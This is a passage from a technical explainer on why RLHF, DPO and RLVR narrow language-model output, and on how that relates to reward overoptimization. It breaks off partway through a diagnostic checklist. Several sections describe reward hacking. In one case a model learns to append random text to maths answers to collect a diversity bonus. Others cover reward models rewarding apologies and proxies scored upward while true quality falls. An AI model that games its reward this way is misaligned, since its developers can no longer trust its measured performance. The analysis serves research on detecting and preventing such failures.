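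$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same solution.

For any two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels out:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

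A small difference in reward can make one answer much more frequent than another after tuning. If two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the better answer becomes $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as the other. It ends up with about 95% of their combined probability.

The penalty does little to prevent this because it is small when a model gives up one of two equally likely answers. Always choosing the better one raises the average reward by 0.15. The KL divergence from an even split is then $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so the penalty is only 0.07 after multiplication by $\beta$. The reward also depends on each answer separately, so a model gains nothing by telling a different joke next time.

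*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio to argue that the usual training objective has a narrow solution even with perfect optimization. The paper describes 0.001 as a common value of $\beta$. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers makes the higher-reward answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. The 2026 version states the general claim slightly more cautiously, saying that under common settings the solution tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region.

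*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the reward term, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. The optimal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward, so two answers with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 get 60% and 40%. Thousands of bad answers with small positive rewards could still add up to a large share of the probability, which is one reason to keep a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

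By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The disagreement is about the definition of mode collapse. The proof shows that every answer with some probability in the reference model keeps a probability above zero, but that includes answers with a probability of $10^{-43}$, which no user will ever see.

#### Answers with the same reward

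When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential term equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference model prefers one correct proof to another by 15 to 1, the trained model should too, whatever the value of $\beta$. Equal rewards are common in RLVR, where every correct answer usually scores 1. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse because training never promotes the rarer solution, but equal rewards only preserve an existing imbalance among correct answers and don't create one.

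In their own experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 and gave both the same reward. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model had preferred, but apparently at least one settled on 2. The formula predicts neither the near-total loss of one answer nor a reversal of the base model's preference.

The path that training takes can explain part of the difference. Consider a model that gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another 20%, and wrong answers the remaining 40%. If we treat each answer as a single choice and ignore the KL penalty, a training step changes its logit in proportion to

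$$p(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward, here 0.6. The common correct answer gains $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ and the rare one gains $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. The common answer therefore pulls further ahead, although both are correct. Random sampling adds to the effect, since an answer that happens to come up more often gets more reinforcement. A weak penalty may take a very long time to undo this.

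The solution therefore indicates the direction of training but not where it will stop, which is consistent with the unexpected effect of a stronger KL penalty in the experiments by Kirk and colleagues.

### What "mode-seeking" does and does not explain

A common explanation of mode collapse is that RLHF uses reverse KL divergence, which is often called "mode-seeking". KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, is large if the model $p$ puts probability where the target $q$ has almost none, while forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, is large if the model puts almost no probability on something the target covers.

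Reverse KL's reputation for dropping peaks comes from fitting a simple curve to a complicated target. If the target has two peaks and the model is a single bell curve, minimizing reverse KL puts the curve over one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both peaks and the empty space between them. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated this exercise with a model that could set the probability of every outcome separately, and both kinds of KL recovered both peaks. A language model is much closer to this flexible model than to a single bell curve, so the direction of KL alone poorly explains why a model loses a peak that the target contains.

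The KL term in RLHF also compares the model with the reference model, rather than with some ideal set of answers. Switching to forward KL changes the solution itself, to

$$p^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies both formulas to two equally likely answers with a reward gap of 0.3:

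| $\beta$ | Solution with reverse KL | Solution with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% and 43% | 57% and 43% |
| 0.3 | 73% and 27% | 71% and 29% |
| 0.1 | 95% and 5% | 86% and 14% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100%, and about 1 in 10 trillion | 98.4% and 1.6% |

When $\beta$ is small, forward KL leaves the lower-reward answer with much more probability than reverse KL does, but the higher-reward answer still gets most of the probability. When rewards are equal, both formulas keep the starting ratio between the answers' probabilities. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes replacing reverse KL to prevent the loss of diversity in RLVR. Using a different divergence can preserve answers that would otherwise nearly vanish, but at the optimum it cannot make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

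"Mode-seeking" is more useful for describing how training proceeds. GX-Chen and colleagues show that each step of the ordinary objective reduces the reverse KL divergence from the current model to the solution. The model learns from its own samples, so it gets no information about good answers that it never produces. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, which does attribute the collapse to reverse KL, describes how training reinforces the first successful solution the model finds, and the model stops exploring alternatives.

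### When the majority takes everything

On questions of taste, a model could give each answer as often as people prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes this as the goal and shows that RLHF generally fails to achieve it, even with a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly.

Reward models usually assume that the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ is

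$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

If 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, the reward for tea is therefore higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that suggests both equally often, the trained model would suggest tea 70% of the time. Other settings give different results:

| Reference model, tea and coffee | $\beta$ | Trained model, tea and coffee |
|---|---|---|
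| 50% and 50% | 1 | 70% and 30% |
| 10% and 90% | 1 | 21% and 79% |
| 1% and 99% | 1 | 2% and 98% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.1 | 99.98% and 0.02% |

In the second and third rows, the tuned model favors the reference model's preferred answer over the one most people prefer. In the last row, $\beta$ is so low that an answer preferred by 70% of people gets nearly all the probability. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the answer a minority prefers gets almost no probability. They also prove that the reference model's influence remains when KL is replaced with any other member of a broad family of divergences, the f-divergences.

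They looked for this by sampling pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models usually assigned one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. Differences in length probably explain much of the imbalance, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the text gets longer. There are also thousands of ways to recommend tea, and the probability that a model recommends it is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. An extreme ratio between the probabilities of two texts is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped expressing an opinion.

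Matching preferences is also the wrong goal for many questions. If 20% of people prefer an incorrect answer about a medicine's dose, a model should not give that answer 20% of the time.

### A taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed verbalized sampling, trace mode collapse to the people who supply the preferences. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to process. Raters may therefore favour a typical answer over an unusual one of the same quality, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. They model it by adding a term to the reward:

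$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the solution for RLHF gives

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

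Any positive bias makes the power $\gamma$ greater than 1. If $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it is 3. Tuning then moves the probabilities of two equally good answers from 60% and 40% to about 77% and 23%, because $0.6^3 = 0.216$ and $0.4^3 = 0.064$ are in that ratio. Without the bias, the probabilities would stay at 60% and 40%. Typicality bias can therefore explain why tuning concentrates probability on fewer answers even when the answers are equally good, as they often are in jokes and stories. The effect resembles lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

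Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a margin of error of 0.07.

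These results are good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but some of that preference may not be bias. A predictable answer may also be clearer or better organized, and matching answers on correctness does not control for that.

The estimates also cannot be used directly in the formula for $\gamma$, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Suppose two 100-token answers differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token. With $\alpha = 0.57$, the bias adds 0.057 to the reward gap on the per-token scale and 5.7 on the whole-answer scale. The size of the effect in actual training is therefore still unknown.

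Collecting more ratings would not help remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that a reward model with perfect estimates of preferences can reproduce it exactly, however large the dataset.

### Remedies as tests of the causes

If one of these mechanisms matters, changing only that mechanism should preserve diversity. Several training methods come close to testing this.

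#### A different loss for the same examples

Li, Chen and colleagues replaced the usual supervised loss with GEM. In its simplest form, GEM raises the logit of the demonstrated token and lowers only that of the model's most likely token, stopping once the demonstrated token becomes the most likely. Training on "coffee" would make it more likely than "tea" without driving the probability of "tea" to zero. The full version has a setting, also called $\beta$, that makes the final probabilities more even. If 90% of the examples use "coffee" and 10% use "tea", ordinary training settles at those shares, while GEM with $\beta$ = 0.5 settles at 75% and 25%.

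On models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, GEM performed about as well as the usual loss and produced clearly more varied output. With repeated sampling from Llama-3.1-8B, GEM scored 5 points higher on chat and 8 points higher on programming. Both methods used the same examples, so these results support the claim that the usual loss contributes to narrowing. They are weaker evidence of how much narrowness comes from the examples themselves, since GEM adds variety beyond what the examples contain.

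GEM is also hard to reconcile with the simple "mode-seeking" account. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that it corresponds to minimizing reverse KL with an added reward for entropy, and that combination makes output more varied.

#### Separate weights for entropy and familiarity

The KL penalty combines two different pressures, as a lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* makes explicit:

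$$-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = H(p) + \sum_y p(y) \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ rewards variety, and the sum rewards text that the reference model finds likely. Ordinary RLHF gives both the weight $\beta$. If entropy has its own weight $\eta$, the solution becomes

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\,e^{r(y)/\eta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the reward gap of 0.3 gives the two answers probabilities of 73% and 27% instead of 95% and 5%. Two equally rewarded answers that start at 60% and 40% move to 53% and 47%. Setting both weights to 0.3 would soften the effect of the reward gap just as much but leave the 60/40 split unchanged. Weights of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.3$ would also cancel the typicality bias in the earlier example, because the power of 3 would fall back to 1.

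Bad text also becomes more likely. An answer that is a thousand times less likely than another under the reference model becomes only ten times less likely if the reward model wrongly gives both the same score.

Soft Preference Learning separates the two terms in this way. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) says it improves variety in wording and meaning, which fits the idea that the ordinary KL penalty protects diversity too weakly.

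Xiao and colleagues also use an entropy bonus, but only for answers to which the reference model assigns reasonably high probability. With $\beta = 1$, their method reduced the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This supports their claim that the reference model distorts preferences, but it does not show that output became more varied. In the Llama-2 runs with $\beta = 0.1$, the mismatch fell from 1.53 to 1.33, but entropy was about the same (0.92 with ordinary RLHF and 0.90 with their method), and answers nearly doubled in length.

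#### Extra reward for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by changing the rewards. Their method, MARA, picks the most likely good answer $z$ as an anchor and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\,\big(\ln p_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

If $z$ is 15 times as likely as $y$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, the bonus is $0.1 \times \ln 15 = 0.27$, which makes them equally likely in the solution. In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced both almost equally often. MARA worked with both reverse and forward KL, while neither preserved diversity with the original rewards. This is the clearest evidence that the shape of the solution affects diversity more than the direction of KL does.

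The results for chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues used a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B, which they then tested on creative questions. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same prompt.

| Model | Variety of wording (EAD) | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
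| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA with forward KL | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Every method increased the variety of wording but reduced the variety of meaning, as tuning had done to the stories by Olmo 3 Think. MARA did not recover the lost semantic diversity. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so even the rise from 4.01 to 4.62 is weak evidence. GRPO also left the number of distinct kinds almost unchanged, so training ended far from the single-peaked solution that the theory describes.

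MARA makes good texts equally likely, but it doesn't do the same for good ideas. One idea can be worded in thousands of ways, so much of the variety MARA adds may be different wordings of the same idea.

#### Reward for saying something different

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that directly rewards differences in meaning. DARLING samples several answers to a prompt and uses a classifier to group those that mean the same. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four programming jokes rely on the same pun, those two each keep two-thirds of their score.

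Training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already tuned, and used 10,000 user prompts. One alternative gave higher rewards to unlikely answers. Another, diverse preference optimization (DivPO), changed how the pairs for DPO were selected. It chose the most unusual of the good answers and rejected the most common of the bad ones.

| Training | Distinct answers per prompt | Distinct four-word sequences | Win rate on a chat benchmark |
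|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely answers | 3.53 | 93.2% | 45.6% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 94.1% | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |

Training for quality alone cut the number of distinct answers by more than half but lowered the share of distinct four-word sequences by only about one percentage point, so a measure of wording would have shown almost none of the loss.

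DARLING improved quality without reducing variety, so better answers do not have to be more alike. Its success supports the view that ordinary rewards cause collapse because they score each answer on its own. Rewarding unlikely answers partly worked, which fits the finding that common answers have an advantage when rewards are equal.

Li, Zhang and colleagues give an example from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that was asked for one place to shop for a leather wallet. Before training with DARLING, the model answered Amazon all four times. Afterwards, it answered Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each.

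Rewards for diversity can also encourage nonsense. *Forty Shades of Blue* therefore rewards difference only in answers above a quality threshold, and penalizes switching languages and excessive length. It assigns the model numbered roles during training and rewards each role for differing from the others. Qwen3-8B named 40 shades of blue in 100 answers after this training, compared with about 18 before. Its average embedding distance was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO. Part of the variety comes from using a different role in each prompt, and without the roles the model returns to its standard behaviour. The result shows that a model with a narrow range of default answers can still produce a wide range on request, but it does not identify what made the default narrow.

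#### A test that is still missing

DivPO comes closest to testing the effect of the preference data, because it keeps the DPO method and changes which answers count as better. Tuning with DivPO lost far fewer distinct answers than tuning with GRPO, but the two use different algorithms, and the comparison did not include ordinary DPO. DivPO also favours unusual answers, which goes further than removing a bias towards typical text.

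Verbalized sampling does not single out typicality bias as the cause either, because it could work after any process that made other answers unlikely without removing them. A direct test would estimate how much raters favour typical text, then train two copies of a model that differ only in whether that amount is subtracted from the reward.

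## What narrowing shows about reward overoptimization

A reward model trained on people's choices also learns their biases, such as a preference for familiar text. Its score is therefore a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what developers want. The gold reward is the actual goal, or the best available measure of it. Reward overoptimization means raising the proxy reward so far that the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

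Narrow output alone does not show that training has overoptimized the reward. Overoptimization concerns how good a model's answers are rather than how many kinds it gives, so either overoptimization or a loss of diversity can occur without the other. *GARDO* (2025), which is about image generators, does link the two, describing reduced diversity as a significant consequence of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward).

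### The founding experiment

Collecting human ratings at every step of training would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy and used the gold model only to check the results.

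Both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling were used to optimize against the proxy. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence from the starting model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model scores zero, the gold curves are

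$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it wears off, and both differ between the two methods. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. At $d = 3$, or about 22,000 answers, it falls to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

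Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting high proxy scores partly selects favorable noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but still rises. A fall requires another cause, such as a proxy that becomes inaccurate on unusual text. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

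Because the set-up relies on a gold model, it misses errors that arise when human raters misjudge what they want. The curves also do not measure diversity.

### What later work confirmed and changed

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), DPO's win rate for every base model tested rose for the first few epochs and then dropped.

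Detailed grading criteria do not prevent reward overoptimization. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies models trained with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that refining the rubrics with several excellent, varied answers delayed the decline.

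Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest possible gain in gold reward is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of gold rewards and $p$ the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it very slowly, since squaring the number of comparisons adds only about 40%.

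Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than for this exact formula. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training one against the proxies.

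A proxy's accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to how much optimization it can withstand. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using other Qwen3 models to judge which of two stories was better. Judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate on existing stories, but training with judges that answered immediately led to stories with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

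### Narrowing under a good reward

Even an accurate reward can narrow a model's output, because a weak KL penalty turns a small difference in reward into a near-certain choice. If a model is asked to name a boat and one name is slightly better than ten other good ones, the optimal policy is to suggest that name nearly every time, and the gold reward rises throughout training.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates narrowing at small scale, using models that predict each token only from the one before it. A sequence earns a reward if it is valid, so the reward has no error to exploit. Across eight random starting models, training with a weak KL penalty raised the share of valid sequences to 99.6%, while average entropy fell to 0.23, close to the minimum of zero.

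In large models, higher quality often comes with less variety. Karouzos and colleagues had a judge model compare the models' news summaries with reference summaries. The Olmo 3 base model won 26% to 48% of these comparisons, while the two fully tuned models won 83% to 95%, despite their much lower diversity.

The story-writing experiment gives a more extreme example. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. In one run, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating had the same opening line. The judge compares two stories for one prompt, so it cannot penalize a line that also opens the stories for other prompts. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues more generally that scoring answers individually cannot reveal a collapse when every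 collapsed answer is good.

This example is less clear-cut than the small-scale one because the gold judge may have flaws of its own. It belongs to the same model family as the proxies and supplied their training labels. The gold judge rated this run's stories well above those from the matching run with a reasoning judge, but a different model preferred this run's stories in only 17 of 40 comparisons. Forty comparisons are too few to settle which judge is right.

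### Overoptimization with varied answers

Many different bad answers can score well under a flawed reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers with apologies. Many different useless answers can begin with "I'm sorry", and if they all score equally well, the reward doesn't push a model toward any one of them.

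*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports a case with grade-school maths problems, where the reward combined a check of the final answer with a bonus for diversity. The model learned to solve the problem and then add random text, which earned it both the reward for a correct answer and the bonus. When the researchers reduced the bonus for text unrelated to the question, the model switched to random text superficially related to it. The problem did not occur with a reward model that scored the whole response. The case shows that a flawed reward can produce high measured diversity, but it does not show how often ordinary training produces varied bad text, because diversity was part of the proxy reward here.

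Stronger optimization can increase variety even when the reward includes no bonus for it. *Preference Optimization Improves Definition Generation* (2026) used DPO on models that write dictionary definitions, and found that loosening the constraint that keeps the tuned model close to the starting model made the definitions more varied.

### Why KL divergence and entropy cannot separate the cases

Suppose a model starts with 8,000 equally likely answers and training leaves it with 1,000, again equally likely. The KL divergence from the starting model is $\ln 8 = 2.08$ and the entropy is $\ln 1000 = 6.91$, whichever answers remain:

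| Remaining answers | KL divergence | Entropy | Gold reward | Range of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 best, on many ideas | 2.08 | 6.91 | Rises | Wide |
| One good idea in 1,000 wordings | 2.08 | 6.91 | Rises | Narrow |
| 1,000 varied bad answers with an apology | 2.08 | 6.91 | Falls | Wide |
| One bad idea in 1,000 wordings | 2.08 | 6.91 | Falls | Narrow |

Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. Its KL divergence depends only on $n$, so a reward model that ranks answers perfectly and one that ranks them backwards produce the same value.

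KL divergence is not a consistent measure of how hard a model has been optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward. They point out that changes unrelated to the reward increase KL divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot and add little. Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the DPO penalty and got their best stories, by gold rating, with the weakest penalty. Between the strongest penalty and the weakest, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, and the KL divergence at that peak rose from about 0.06 to 0.89.

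A low KL divergence doesn't rule out overoptimization either. Suppose the starting model gives a particular worthless answer one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000 when ordinary answers average zero. If training raises its frequency to one in a thousand, the average proxy reward rises by 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.006. The other 99.9% of answers are the same as before, so neither average quality nor diversity changes noticeably.

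In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reward has heavy tails, meaning that extreme scores are not rare enough, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero and the true benefit disappears. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails and so showed little sign of this problem. They also searched for text that scored extremely high on one of the models. If 1% of answers had been the highest-scoring text they found, the average reward would have risen by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

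### Biases that make answers worse and more alike

Narrowing and overoptimization are most likely to occur together when the reward model overrates a feature that the tuned model can add to almost any answer, such as extra length, a list or a fashionable word.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. A second rewrite removed the feature, so that both versions were rewrites. They compared the choices of reward models and chatbot judges with the majority vote of three people.

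The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. They disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases across all five features, but in only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too. A chatbot that turns every answer into a list may therefore be meeting a real preference, even if the result is monotonous. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, so training towards those features would be overoptimization.

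Some of this bias was already in the training data. People had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time. The reward models exaggerated such patterns. In the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled worse reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

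Ettinger and colleagues also found that their unfiltered preference data for Olmo 3 was biased towards longer answers. Controlling for length during DPO made the model's answers much shorter but somewhat reduced its performance.

#### Particular words

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward) compares how the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts. From the base to the tuned version, "nuanced" as an adjective rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words, and "underscore" as a verb rose from 4.3 to 124.9. This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the tuned version had gone through both instruction tuning and DPO, and the comparison does not show which stage caused the increases.

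They therefore tested whether raters like these words. From thousands of generated abstracts, they chose 30 pairs of similar length and content, with many of the words in one abstract and few in the other. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that often rates answers for AI companies. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words.

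Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis accounts for differences between people and between pairs. Its results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts an even split within the margin of error.

Even a preference this slight could have a large effect. Suppose a reward model reproduced it exactly and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.02. If two versions of a text were equally likely before tuning, the optimal policy would produce the preferred one about 99 times as often as the other. Tuning could therefore turn a weak preference into a near-universal verbal habit even if the reward model is accurate. The habit would still be overoptimization if users dislike what the raters liked.

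"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, doesn't fit this account. When the version with more of the words included "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and suggest that the word may have stood out to readers. If the original raters reacted the same way, something other than their preferences made the word so common.

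### Overtraining on an accurate reward

The automatic checks in RLVR make a flawed reward much less likely, but diversity can still collapse, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty.

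After the fifth epoch, success on the training problems climbed from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on new problems of the same kind stayed at about 72%. On two harder sets of problems, the later epochs brought almost no gain on a single attempt and a clear loss over many:

| Average of two benchmarks | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on one attempt | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Correct at least once in 256 attempts | 75.2% | 70.6% |

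Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to training on problems that the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem one time in eight, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is $(7/8)^{256}$, or about $10^{-15}$. Further training on that problem can hardly raise the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions that the model already produces most often. During training, the share of problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16% to 64%.

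One success in eight attempts can also be luck. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 4% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and only a 72% chance in 256. The model can still improve on such problems, though Chen and colleagues estimate that nearly all the remaining benefit lies in problems with no successes.

Researchers tested the explanation by changing which problems the model learned from. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised the 256-attempt score above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes could lower the score, and the declines grew with the success rate. During ordinary training, the model began solving some problems that the base model never solved in 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that it previously could.

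With a training method that gives less weight to successes, stopping after five epochs instead of 20 raised the 256-attempt score on one benchmark from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 38.9% to 36.0%. The base model's 256-attempt score was 80.9%.

Whether this counts as reward overoptimization depends on what we treat as the proxy. The reward for each answer is essentially correct. But Gao and colleagues note that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the score on a limited set of examples is the proxy for performance on new ones. By that definition, the later epochs are a mild case, because success on the training problems kept rising while accuracy on new ones did not. The loss of diversity is a separate effect, which single-attempt accuracy does not measure. All of these results come from one model size and one training set.

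### The missing measurements

Few published experiments track both gold reward and diversity throughout training. Raychev and colleagues saved stories every ten steps and rated them with the gold judge, but they checked for repetition only at the best checkpoints in two settings. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and coverage at successive epochs, but their reward was too accurate to produce the usual fall in gold reward. We therefore don't know whether diversity typically starts to fall before, when or after gold reward peaks. If diversity reliably fell first, its fall could serve as an early warning of overoptimization. Repeating the experiment by Gao and colleagues with 16 answers per prompt at every checkpoint would help answer this.

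### A diagnostic procedure

A developer can look for both problems in a single training run:

1. Save about ten checkpoints, including the starting model, and sample answers from each as in the earlier plan with 200 prompts. Use prompts that are not in the training data.
2. Score the answers with the proxy reward and with an independent measure of quality. People are best. A judge model should come from a different family and learn from different data, because a judge that shares the proxy's biases will miss them.
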